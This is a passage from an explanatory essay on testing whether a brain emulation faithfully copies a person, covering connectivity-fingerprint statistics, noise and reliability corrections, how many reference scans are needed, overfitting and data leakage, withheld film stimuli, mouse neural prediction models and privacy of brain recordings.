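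The tester wants to wrongly reject no more than 5 percent of faithful copies. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold is

0.599 − 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.46

The altered copy's scores have the same spread around 0.58, and only 8 percent fall below 0.46, so the tester would miss the alteration 92 percent of the time. The test would also pass about 39 percent of strangers.

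A result this weak should barely change anyone's belief about whether a copy is faithful. If 100 out of 1,000 copies have this alteration, the test rejects about eight of them, along with 45 of the 900 faithful ones, so about 85 percent of the rejected copies are faithful. Among the copies that pass, 9.7 percent are altered, compared with 10 percent before the test.

Averaging several comparisons would help. To detect the alteration 80 percent of the time while keeping false alarms at 5 percent, the number of independent comparisons has to be

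n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.083 / 0.019]² = 118

where 0.019 is the difference between the two averages and 0.842 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 80 percent.

The standard deviation of 0.083 is probably too high for checking one person. It combines scores from people whose scans differ in consistency, and it may also combine scans taken during different activities. If one person's scores varied half as much, the tester would need 30 comparisons instead of 118, but a single comparison would still detect the alteration only 12 percent of the time.

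### Why rerunning the emulation helps so little

An emulation could be scanned 118 times in a simulated scanner in an afternoon, but the 118 comparisons would not be independent if there was only one reference scan of the original person. If the person slept badly the night before that scan, for example, every run would be compared with the same unusual pattern. Averaging the runs would reduce the variation between them, but not the noise in the reference scan.

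If half of the variance in the scores comes from the reference scan, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below 0.083 × √0.5 = 0.059, however many times the emulation runs. With a threshold adjusted to keep false alarms at 5 percent, unlimited runs would raise the chance of detecting the alteration only from 8 to 9 percent. (Runs that start from the same state with the same inputs and random numbers wouldn't even do that, because they would be identical.)

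Pairing the same scans in different ways doesn't create independent evidence. O'Connor and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.598 to 0.600 for the average same-person correlation. An interval that narrow would require more than 10,000 independent comparisons, but their analysis drew on about 480 scans of ten people. With a different ten people, the average could easily fall outside that interval.

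The tester therefore needs more reference sessions. The person would have to provide 118 if the tester ran the emulation once for each session. If half the variance came from the emulation and the tester removed that half by running the emulation many times, 59 sessions would be enough.

### How noise lowers the score

Noise also lowers the average score, so a faithful copy can look like a poor one. The rule is the same as for correlations between connectivity and test scores:

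observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reference × reliability of emulation's list)

The true correlation is what the tester would find if both lists were free of noise. The formula applies to the part of the pattern that is specific to the person, so the tester first has to subtract the population average from both lists.

Xu, Reiss and Cribben (2020), in *Generalized reliability based on distances*, give a way to calculate the reliability of a whole list of edges:

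reliability = 1 − (average squared distance between scans of the same person) / (average squared distance between scans of different people)

If every list has the same mean and standard deviation, the squared distance between two lists is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. For the serial scans, the reliability is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.599) / (1 − 0.445) = 0.28

This is close to the median of 0.27 that O'Connor and colleagues found for single edges. Xu and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.38 for scans of 25 other people, and 0.49 when they used only the default mode network.

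Averaging the edges from several reference sessions raises their reliability. The table applies the averaging formula from the discussion of scan length to a starting reliability of 0.28, the value for ten-minute sessions on different days. It assumes that the tester has averaged enough runs of the emulation to bring the reliability of the emulation's edge list to nearly 1. The altered copy is the one from the example above, whose true correlation with the person works out to 0.88.

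| Reference sessions | Total scanning time | Reliability of the average | Expected score, perfect copy | Expected score, altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 24 | 4 hours | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 118 | 19 hours 40 minutes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

A perfect copy scores 0.53 against a single session, lower than an altered copy scores against five sessions. A pass mark therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester reports how much reference data it is based on.

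The tester can also rearrange the formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A corrected value of 1 would mean that the two patterns were identical apart from noise, and a value below 1 would mean a real difference. Siems and Siegel (2020), in *Dissociated neuronal phase- and amplitude-coupling patterns in the human brain*, used this correction on MEG recordings of 95 people to test whether two ways of measuring the coupling between brain regions gave the same pattern. They found real differences across most of the cortex.

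The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. Siems and Siegel warn that corrected values vary more when reliability is low. With one reference session, the tester divides by 0.53, which nearly doubles any random error in the score. A perfect copy could then score 0.8 or an impossible 1.2.

The tester also has to measure reliability across different days. Two halves of one session share the person's mood, alertness and caffeine intake, so they agree better than scans from different days. If the halves had a reliability of 0.50 and scans from different days only 0.28, a perfect copy as variable as the person would get a corrected score of 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56, and the tester would mistake ordinary day-to-day variation for a serious fault in the copy.

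### How many reference sessions a person would need

The number of scanning sessions needed depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. Between 11 and 24 ten-minute sessions would be enough to map the person's pattern well and might reveal a large fault. Detecting the alteration in the example would take between 59 and 118 sessions, or about 30 if the person's scans were unusually consistent and the tester used one run for each.

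Published recommendations are much lower. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* cites estimates of more than 30 minutes of scanning with little head movement, and *Size and Topography of the Brain's Functional Networks with Psychotic Experiences* cites at least 40 to 60 minutes. But these are the amounts needed to map a person's networks, not to detect a small change in them. The recommendations also depend on the length of the recording that researchers use as their standard. According to *Reliability and clinical utility of spatially constrained estimates of intrinsic functional networks*, studies often recommend scans about half as long as that recording.

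Spreading the scanning over many days is better than doing it all at once. In theory, doubling a recording's length doubles its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the reliability divided by 1 minus the reliability. Xu and colleagues found that in real scans the ratio would probably rise by a factor of only about 1.6, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. They also point out that a longer scan can't average out real differences between days. O'Connor and colleagues found that reliability improved notably between 10 and 30 minutes of data, but they made the longer recordings by joining sessions from different days.

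One person has already been scanned more than 118 times. In *Reproducibility and Temporal Structure in Weekly Resting-State fMRI*, Choe, Jones and colleagues (2015) scanned a healthy man 158 times over 185 weeks, starting when he was 40. His networks were stable overall, but many of the measurements drifted steadily, followed a yearly cycle or stayed unusually high or low for some time. These effects were weakest for the connectivity between networks, which is the most relevant measure here. Even so, sessions a week apart may not be fully independent. If each score correlated at 0.2 with the one before, and that dependence faded steadily over later sessions, the person would need 177 sessions instead of 118.

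### Setting the pass mark

A threshold set on one dataset can be badly wrong for another. In *Longitudinal test-retest neuroimaging data from healthy young adults in southwest China*, scans of the same person correlated at about 0.55. If those scores had the same spread as in the serial scans, a threshold of 0.51 would reject about a third of genuine scans instead of 15 percent.

The tester can avoid this by using the person's own sessions. One way is to compare each session with the average of the others, then compare a single run of the emulation with an average of the same number of sessions. With 19 scores from the person, a faithful emulation should score worst of the 20 only one time in 20, so rejecting any emulation that scores worst gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, without assuming a normal distribution. With five sessions, the lowest possible false alarm rate would be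 one in six.

The tester also has to decide where the burden of proof lies. So far, a copy has passed unless its score was suspiciously low. This gives copies with bad data an advantage, because noisier reference scans make it harder to show that anything is wrong. The tester could instead pass a copy only if its score is too high for an altered one. With a single comparison, the pass mark would have to be 0.58 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.72 to keep an altered copy's chance of passing at 5 percent, and a faithful copy would reach it only 8 percent of the time. With 118 independent comparisons, the pass mark for the average would be 0.593, and a faithful copy would pass 80 percent of the time. Poor data would then count against the company that made the copy, which seems fairer to a family relying on the result, but it could be very unfair to a faithful emulation whose original left too few scans.

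Both rules require someone to choose the smallest change that matters, and nobody knows how to express that threshold as a correlation. The lasting changes in connectivity after psilocybin were hardly larger than ordinary daily variation, and it is unclear how much the people themselves had changed.

More sessions also can't correct a systematic error. In the earlier example of an emulation without a body, the missing blood vessels and breathing lowered a perfect copy's score from 0.70 to 0.60. That drop is five times the shift that would take 118 comparisons to detect, and a mistake in the forward model could have a similar effect. With enough reference sessions, the tester would reject the perfect copy almost every time. The tester would have to estimate the size of this error before choosing a pass mark, and couldn't do so from the person's own repeat scans, because they all come from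 a living body.

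## Testing with scans and stimuli withheld from the builder

Even with plenty of reference scans, a match means little if the builder used those scans to tune the emulation. A builder could have good reason to do this, because microscope images of preserved tissue don't show every property of every neuron, and adjusting the unknown ones until the emulation's activity resembles the person's may well improve the copy. Linssen and Koene expect that some fitting of this kind may be necessary. They don't want test results to become "a score to improve", but they also suggest optimizing emulations for the highest fidelity within a budget, and they expect companies to compete on fidelity. Companies competing this way would find it hard not to treat the tests as such a score.

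*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) goes further and proposes training models of an organism solely on recordings of its neural activity and behavior. These would be simulations by the definition used here. A match between such a model and the recordings it was trained on would show only that the training had worked.

### How tuning produces a match

Suppose a model is a weighted sum of p patterns, and the builder chooses the weights that best fit a reference scan with m edges. Even if the patterns are random, the model will on average account for a share p/m of the variation in the edges. With 9,000 patterns and 35,778 edges, that share is about 25 percent, which gives a correlation of √0.25 = 0.50 from patterns unrelated to the person. An emulation would have trillions of synapses to adjust, although it is not a weighted sum.

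Tuning can mislead even if it changes nothing important. Take the slightly altered copy from the previous section, which scored 0.58 on average. If half of the variance in its scores comes from the emulation, scores from repeated runs against one reference scan have a standard deviation of 0.059. Now suppose that the builder tries 100 values of some setting that makes no real difference, and keeps the one with the best score. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score is

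0.58 + 2.51 × 0.059 = 0.73

This score is above the strict pass mark of 0.72, which an altered copy was supposed to reach only 5 percent of the time. The chosen version is no better than the other 99, and against a new reference scan it would again score 0.58 on average.

This effect occurs whether a person or an AI system does the tuning, and whether or not anyone means to cheat. An automated search that keeps whatever raises the score will produce it, and can try far more than 100 settings.

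### Keeping some of the scans back

The standard remedy is to give the builder only some of the scans and test the emulation on the rest. This works only if nothing about the withheld scans reaches the builder, and small leaks can have large effects. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced leaks into studies that predict traits from connectivity. In one dataset of roughly 500 people, a properly tested model could not predict attention problems (a correlation of 0.01). When the researchers used everyone's data, including the test participants', to choose which connections the model would use, the correlation rose to 0.48. The same leak raised the correlation for age, which was already high, only from 0.80 to 0.83.

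Leaks helped the worst models most, and the same might be true of emulations. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that duplicating 20 percent of the participants, so that some people could appear in both the training and test data, raised the correlation for attention problems by 0.28. Having relatives in both sets raised correlations by at most 0.02 in the full datasets.

An independent organization should therefore keep the withheld scans and limit how often a builder can take the test, because the builder can learn something about the scans from every score. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict people's brain responses, in which each team could submit at most ten sets of predictions in the final round. Ten attempts still leave some room for luck. In the example above, the best of ten would score 0.67 on average, so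 a limit of one attempt would be better for testing an emulation.

*Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) describes how small changes to connectivity data can mislead a classifier. The tester should therefore record the emulation's activity directly rather than accept connectivity data the builder has already computed.

A more basic limit of withholding scans is that one person's scans resemble each other. Suppose the person left 48 ten-minute resting sessions and the tester withheld half of them. Based on the reliabilities in the previous section, a perfect copy should correlate at 0.95 with the average of the 24 withheld sessions, and the slightly altered copy at 0.83. But the average of the builder's 24 sessions would correlate with the withheld average at 0.90, so a program that only stored that average would outscore a real emulation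 with a small fault.

Withheld resting scans can show when a builder has fitted the noise in particular scans, but not when the builder has fitted the person's stable pattern. An emulation can match that pattern and still have the wrong mechanism, because very different connections can produce the same correlations.

Withholding a different kind of scan would make the test harder, though perhaps not completely independent of the data the builder has. *Rest2Visual* (2025) describes a model that uses a person's resting scans to predict their brain's responses to pictures. Its predictions for 125 pictures differed between people about as much as the real responses did, but this alone doesn't show that each prediction resembled the right person's responses. Still, if such methods work, a builder with enough resting scans could partly reconstruct the responses the tester withheld.

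### Showing the person and the emulation the same film

A stronger test would withhold some recordings of the living person's responses to films, stories and choices, which may reveal changes that are silent at rest, and later give the emulation the same material. For a film, the tester would compare the two responses moment by moment:

match in region i = correlation over time between the person's signal in i and the emulation's signal in i

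This test, unlike the connectivity fingerprint, depends on the order of the frames, so the emulation has to respond to the right scene at the right time.

If the person watched an actor's face and the emulation looks at the door behind it, their visual responses will differ even if the copy is perfect. To prevent this, the tester could use an eye-tracking record to point the simulated eyes wherever the person looked. Letting the emulation look around freely would test more of the person's behavior, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret.

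The person has already seen the withheld film, so a faithful emulation should remember it and not be surprised by the ending. The fair comparison is with the person's second viewing, so the person has to watch some films twice. The change from the first viewing to the second could also serve as a memory test. An emulation that responded as if it had never seen the film might have lost the memory, although people also forget films.

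### Subtracting what everyone shares

As with edges, the tester should subtract the population average, because much of the response to a film is the same in everybody. In a hypothetical region, 30 percent of the variance during a film is common to all viewers, 20 percent is a stable feature of this viewer, and 50 percent is noise or a passing state. For this region, the table shows the expected correlation with the person's first viewing, before and after subtracting other people's average response. The correlations apply when the tester has averaged many runs of each emulation to remove its noise, and for simplicity they leave out any effect of remembering the film.

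| Compared with the person's first viewing | Whole response | After subtracting other people's average |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's second viewing | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| A different person | 0.30 | 0 |
| An emulation with only the common response | 0.55 | 0 |
| A perfect emulation | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The emulation in the third row reproduces none of the response that is specific to the person, yet it scores higher than the person does when the whole response is compared.

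Real data show the same problem. *SENSA* (2026) describes a model that predicts EEG responses to pictures. In a test on ten people and 200 pictures, its predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.677. When the researchers paired every prediction with the response to a wrong picture, the correlation was still 0.637. Using the average response to the training pictures as the prediction for every test picture gave 0.660. Nearly all of the model's correlation therefore came from how brains respond to pictures in general.

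*RABBiT* (2026) describes a model that predicts responses to spoken stories in people whose scans it has never received. In the main hearing area, its predictions correlated at about 0.55 with a group's average response, while one listener's response correlated at about 0.27 with the average of the other listeners. A prediction can correlate more strongly than a real listener's response because it contains no noise. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that its model predicts a group's average response better than individual responses. Further training on up to an hour of a person's recordings improved its predictions for that person.

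The tester should withhold the person's choices on test questions as well as the brain recordings. The questions should divide people, such as how much to give to a particular charity. Asking whether to return a lost wallet would be a poor test if 90 percent of people would return it, because an emulation with average values would give the right answer for most originals. Each question should also stand alone, because in a game or a conversation one different move changes everything that follows, and the person's and the emulation's responses can no longer be compared moment by moment.

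### Unfamiliar films are harder

The 2025 Algonauts competition shows how much the choice of withheld stimuli matters. Gifford and colleagues had functional MRI recordings of four people who each watched almost 80 hours of television and films. They gave the teams the responses to 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and ten hours of four films. The teams first predicted responses to another season of *Friends*. In the final round, they had a week to predict responses to two hours of unfamiliar films, whose nature the organizers had kept secret until then. The organizers' simple model had an average correlation of 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

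A tester who withheld only more episodes of the same series would therefore get too favorable a picture. An emulation might have to face a silent comedy after a builder has tuned it on responses to modern dialogue. (The final round did include a silent Charlie Chaplin film.)

The winning team, from Meta, reached an average correlation of 0.215 on the unfamiliar films, according to *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025). The average covers 1,000 brain regions, many of which may hardly respond to a film. One team reached 0.63 in its best region on the same films. The three teams behind the winner were within 0.007 of its score, although their models worked quite differently. Two of the top four used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, one used an older type of network, and Scotti and Tripathy's own team used only simple linear operations.

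None of these models simulates a brain, and they scored about the same although their internal workings have little in common. A good match on withheld films therefore does not, by itself, show that an emulation has the right mechanism. The tester should also train a purely statistical model on the recordings the builder received and give it the same test. If the emulation scores no higher than that model, the test does not show that copying the brain added anything, unless the builder made the emulation without using the recordings.

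### What films bring out in connectivity

Films may also improve the ordinary fingerprint. Finn and Bandettini (2021), in *Movie-watching outperforms rest for functional connectivity-based prediction of behavior*, found that watching films made some of the relevant differences between people easier to see, although one might expect a film to hide them by making everyone's brain activity more alike. They used scans of 176 people from the Human Connectome Project, who had rested and watched film clips in the scanner on two days. From each scan they predicted a cognition score, which combined tests of reading, vocabulary and reasoning. The table gives the correlation between the ranks of the predicted and real scores.

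| Scan | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| First set of clips | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Second set of clips | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Films did better than rest on each day, but rest on the first day did better than both sets of clips on the second. The films always came after the resting scan, so the order could have affected the results. Drowsiness probably doesn't explain the films' advantage, because an eye tracker recorded no more brief lapses into sleep during rest than during the films. Finn and Bandettini also tried to predict an emotion score, which covered life satisfaction, stress and sadness. Only one of the six scans, taken while people watched a film, predicted it significantly, with a correlation of 0.18.

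Some clips predicted cognition much better than others. Less than two and a half minutes of *The Social Network* gave a correlation of 0.38. Clips with more faces tended to predict it better, but they also varied less in brightness, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered.

Zhang, Finn and colleagues (2025), in *View, engage, predict*, used a neural network to analyze data from the same 176 people. Just under three minutes of *The Social Network* gave a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.23 and 0.27 for the two full 15-minute resting scans. An equally long excerpt from a montage of dreary landscapes gave only 0.09. Prediction tended to be better for clips that made viewers' brain activity rise and fall together. The edges that mattered most also varied from clip to clip, so a tester would have to show the emulation the same clips. Because the study reanalyzed old data, it does not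 independently confirm the earlier result.

Esmaeili, Bjørkeli and colleagues (2026), in *Brain cognition gaps reveal associations with dopamine*, provide a more independent test, with 180 people aged 20 to 79. Connectivity during a film predicted working memory with a correlation of 0.57, while resting connectivity did not predict it significantly. For episodic memory, the memory of particular events, the correlation was 0.50 at rest and 0.49 during the film. Age may partly explain these high correlations, since memory and connectivity both change as people get older. When the researchers applied the resting model for episodic memory to a separate group of similar age, the correlation was only 0.24.

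*Act natural* (2022) reports that connectivity during films also predicts a person's brain activity better than connectivity at rest. The advantage of films for telling people apart depends on the region. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* tested 379 regions one at a time. Identification was more accurate with films in 59 regions, mainly visual and temporal areas, and more accurate with rest in four. With less than about five minutes of data, rest was more reliable.

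These findings favor scanning people while they watch films as well as at rest. However, the studies compare different people, and none tests whether film scans are better than resting scans at detecting changes in one person.

### Predicting a mouse's response to something new

Researchers have gone much further in mice, where they can record individual neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed videos to 14 mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They trained the core of a neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, and it learned what the visual systems of different mice have in common. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that depend on the individual, such as the mouse's view of the screen, the effects of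 running and pupil size, and what each neuron responds to.

They measured accuracy with a normalized correlation:

normalized correlation = correlation between predicted and recorded responses / highest correlation that a perfect model could reach

Like the correction in the previous section, this allows for noise. For example, if noise limited a perfect model to a correlation of 0.60, a model that reached 0.39 would have a normalized correlation of 0.65.

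With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model predicted responses to videos outside its training data with a median normalized correlation above 0.65 across neurons. A model trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. The first model also predicted responses to stimulus types absent from its training, including moving dots and patches of stripes. For the stripes, 16 minutes of ordinary video were enough to reach 0.55.

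Wang and colleagues then checked particular properties of the neurons. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically off by 4 degrees. For a broader group of 43 percent, it was typically off by 7 degrees. These comparisons are more informative than one overall score because they show which properties the model reproduces accurately.

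The model is a simulation that covers only part of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen. Its success shows that detailed predictions about new stimuli are possible without an emulation.

Another part of the study used recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex. After making the recordings, researchers preserved the tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. A model fitted to the recordings reached normalized correlations of 0.58 to 0.76 on withheld videos. Someone could try to emulate the same tissue from the microscope images alone and test the emulation against the recordings. The test would be demanding, partly because much of the tissue's input came from neurons outside the imaged block.

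For whole animals, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a benchmark for zebrafish larvae in which a model receives 10 seconds of neural activity and must predict the next 30. They point out that the field has no agreed standard, and suggest combining predictions of activity with tests of behavior and experiments that switch neurons on or off. The switching experiments would be especially useful for checking a mechanism, but researchers could do few of them on a living person.

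### Faster and finer recordings of people

Nobody can record a person's brain the way Wang and colleagues recorded the brains of their mice. The mice were genetically modified so that active neurons lit up, and each had a four-millimeter hole cut in its skull. The table gives rough figures for three methods that can be used on people.

| Method | Speed | Detail | Coverage | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
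| MEG | About a millisecond | Around a centimeter, worse for deep areas | Mostly the cortex | Long sessions sitting still in a shielded room |
| High-field functional MRI | About a second, for a signal that is itself slow | One to two millimeters | Whole brain | Noise, confinement and sometimes dizziness; unsuitable for many people with metal implants |
| Implanted electrodes | Less than a millisecond | From a few millimeters down to single neurons | Small areas around the electrodes | Brain surgery, with a risk of bleeding and infection |

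MEG would probably add the most for the least effort. It could reveal timing errors that the BOLD signal smooths out. The forward model would need the shape of the person's head but no model of the blood vessels, which would remove a large source of systematic error. The main weakness is that many different arrangements of currents inside the head can produce the same magnetic field outside it.

High-field MRI uses a stronger magnet to measure smaller pieces of brain. Finn and Bandettini's scans came from a 7-tesla scanner, more than twice as strong as an ordinary hospital machine, which measured the brain once a second in cubes 1.6 millimeters wide. Each cube has less than a sixth of the volume of a three-millimeter cube but still contains roughly 100,000 neurons. The scanner also still measures blood, so the problems with vessels and slow responses remain.

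Electrodes allow the closest comparison. The tester could find the simulated neurons at the same place in the emulation and compare their firing with the recording, using the measures that Linssen and Koene propose for the network tier. But recording 1,000 neurons would sample only about one in 16 million of those in the cortex, so the tester could easily miss a fault elsewhere. Implanting electrodes would be hard to justify for a healthy person who only wanted to leave better reference data, but a patient who already needed them, for example to find where seizures begin, might agree to some extra recordings.

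Richer recordings also increase the privacy risk. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of 182 people in which commercial software matched faces reconstructed from structural MRI scans to the right photographs 92 to 98 percent of the time, although everyone's photograph was in the collection. Recordings of how someone reacted to family pictures, upsetting films and moral choices could be more sensitive than a face. They also note that the European Union's main data protection law does not cover the dead, although member states can make their own rules. Under the usual plan for uploading, the person would be dead before anyone used the recordings, so the person should decide beforehand who may keep the recordings and for what purpose.
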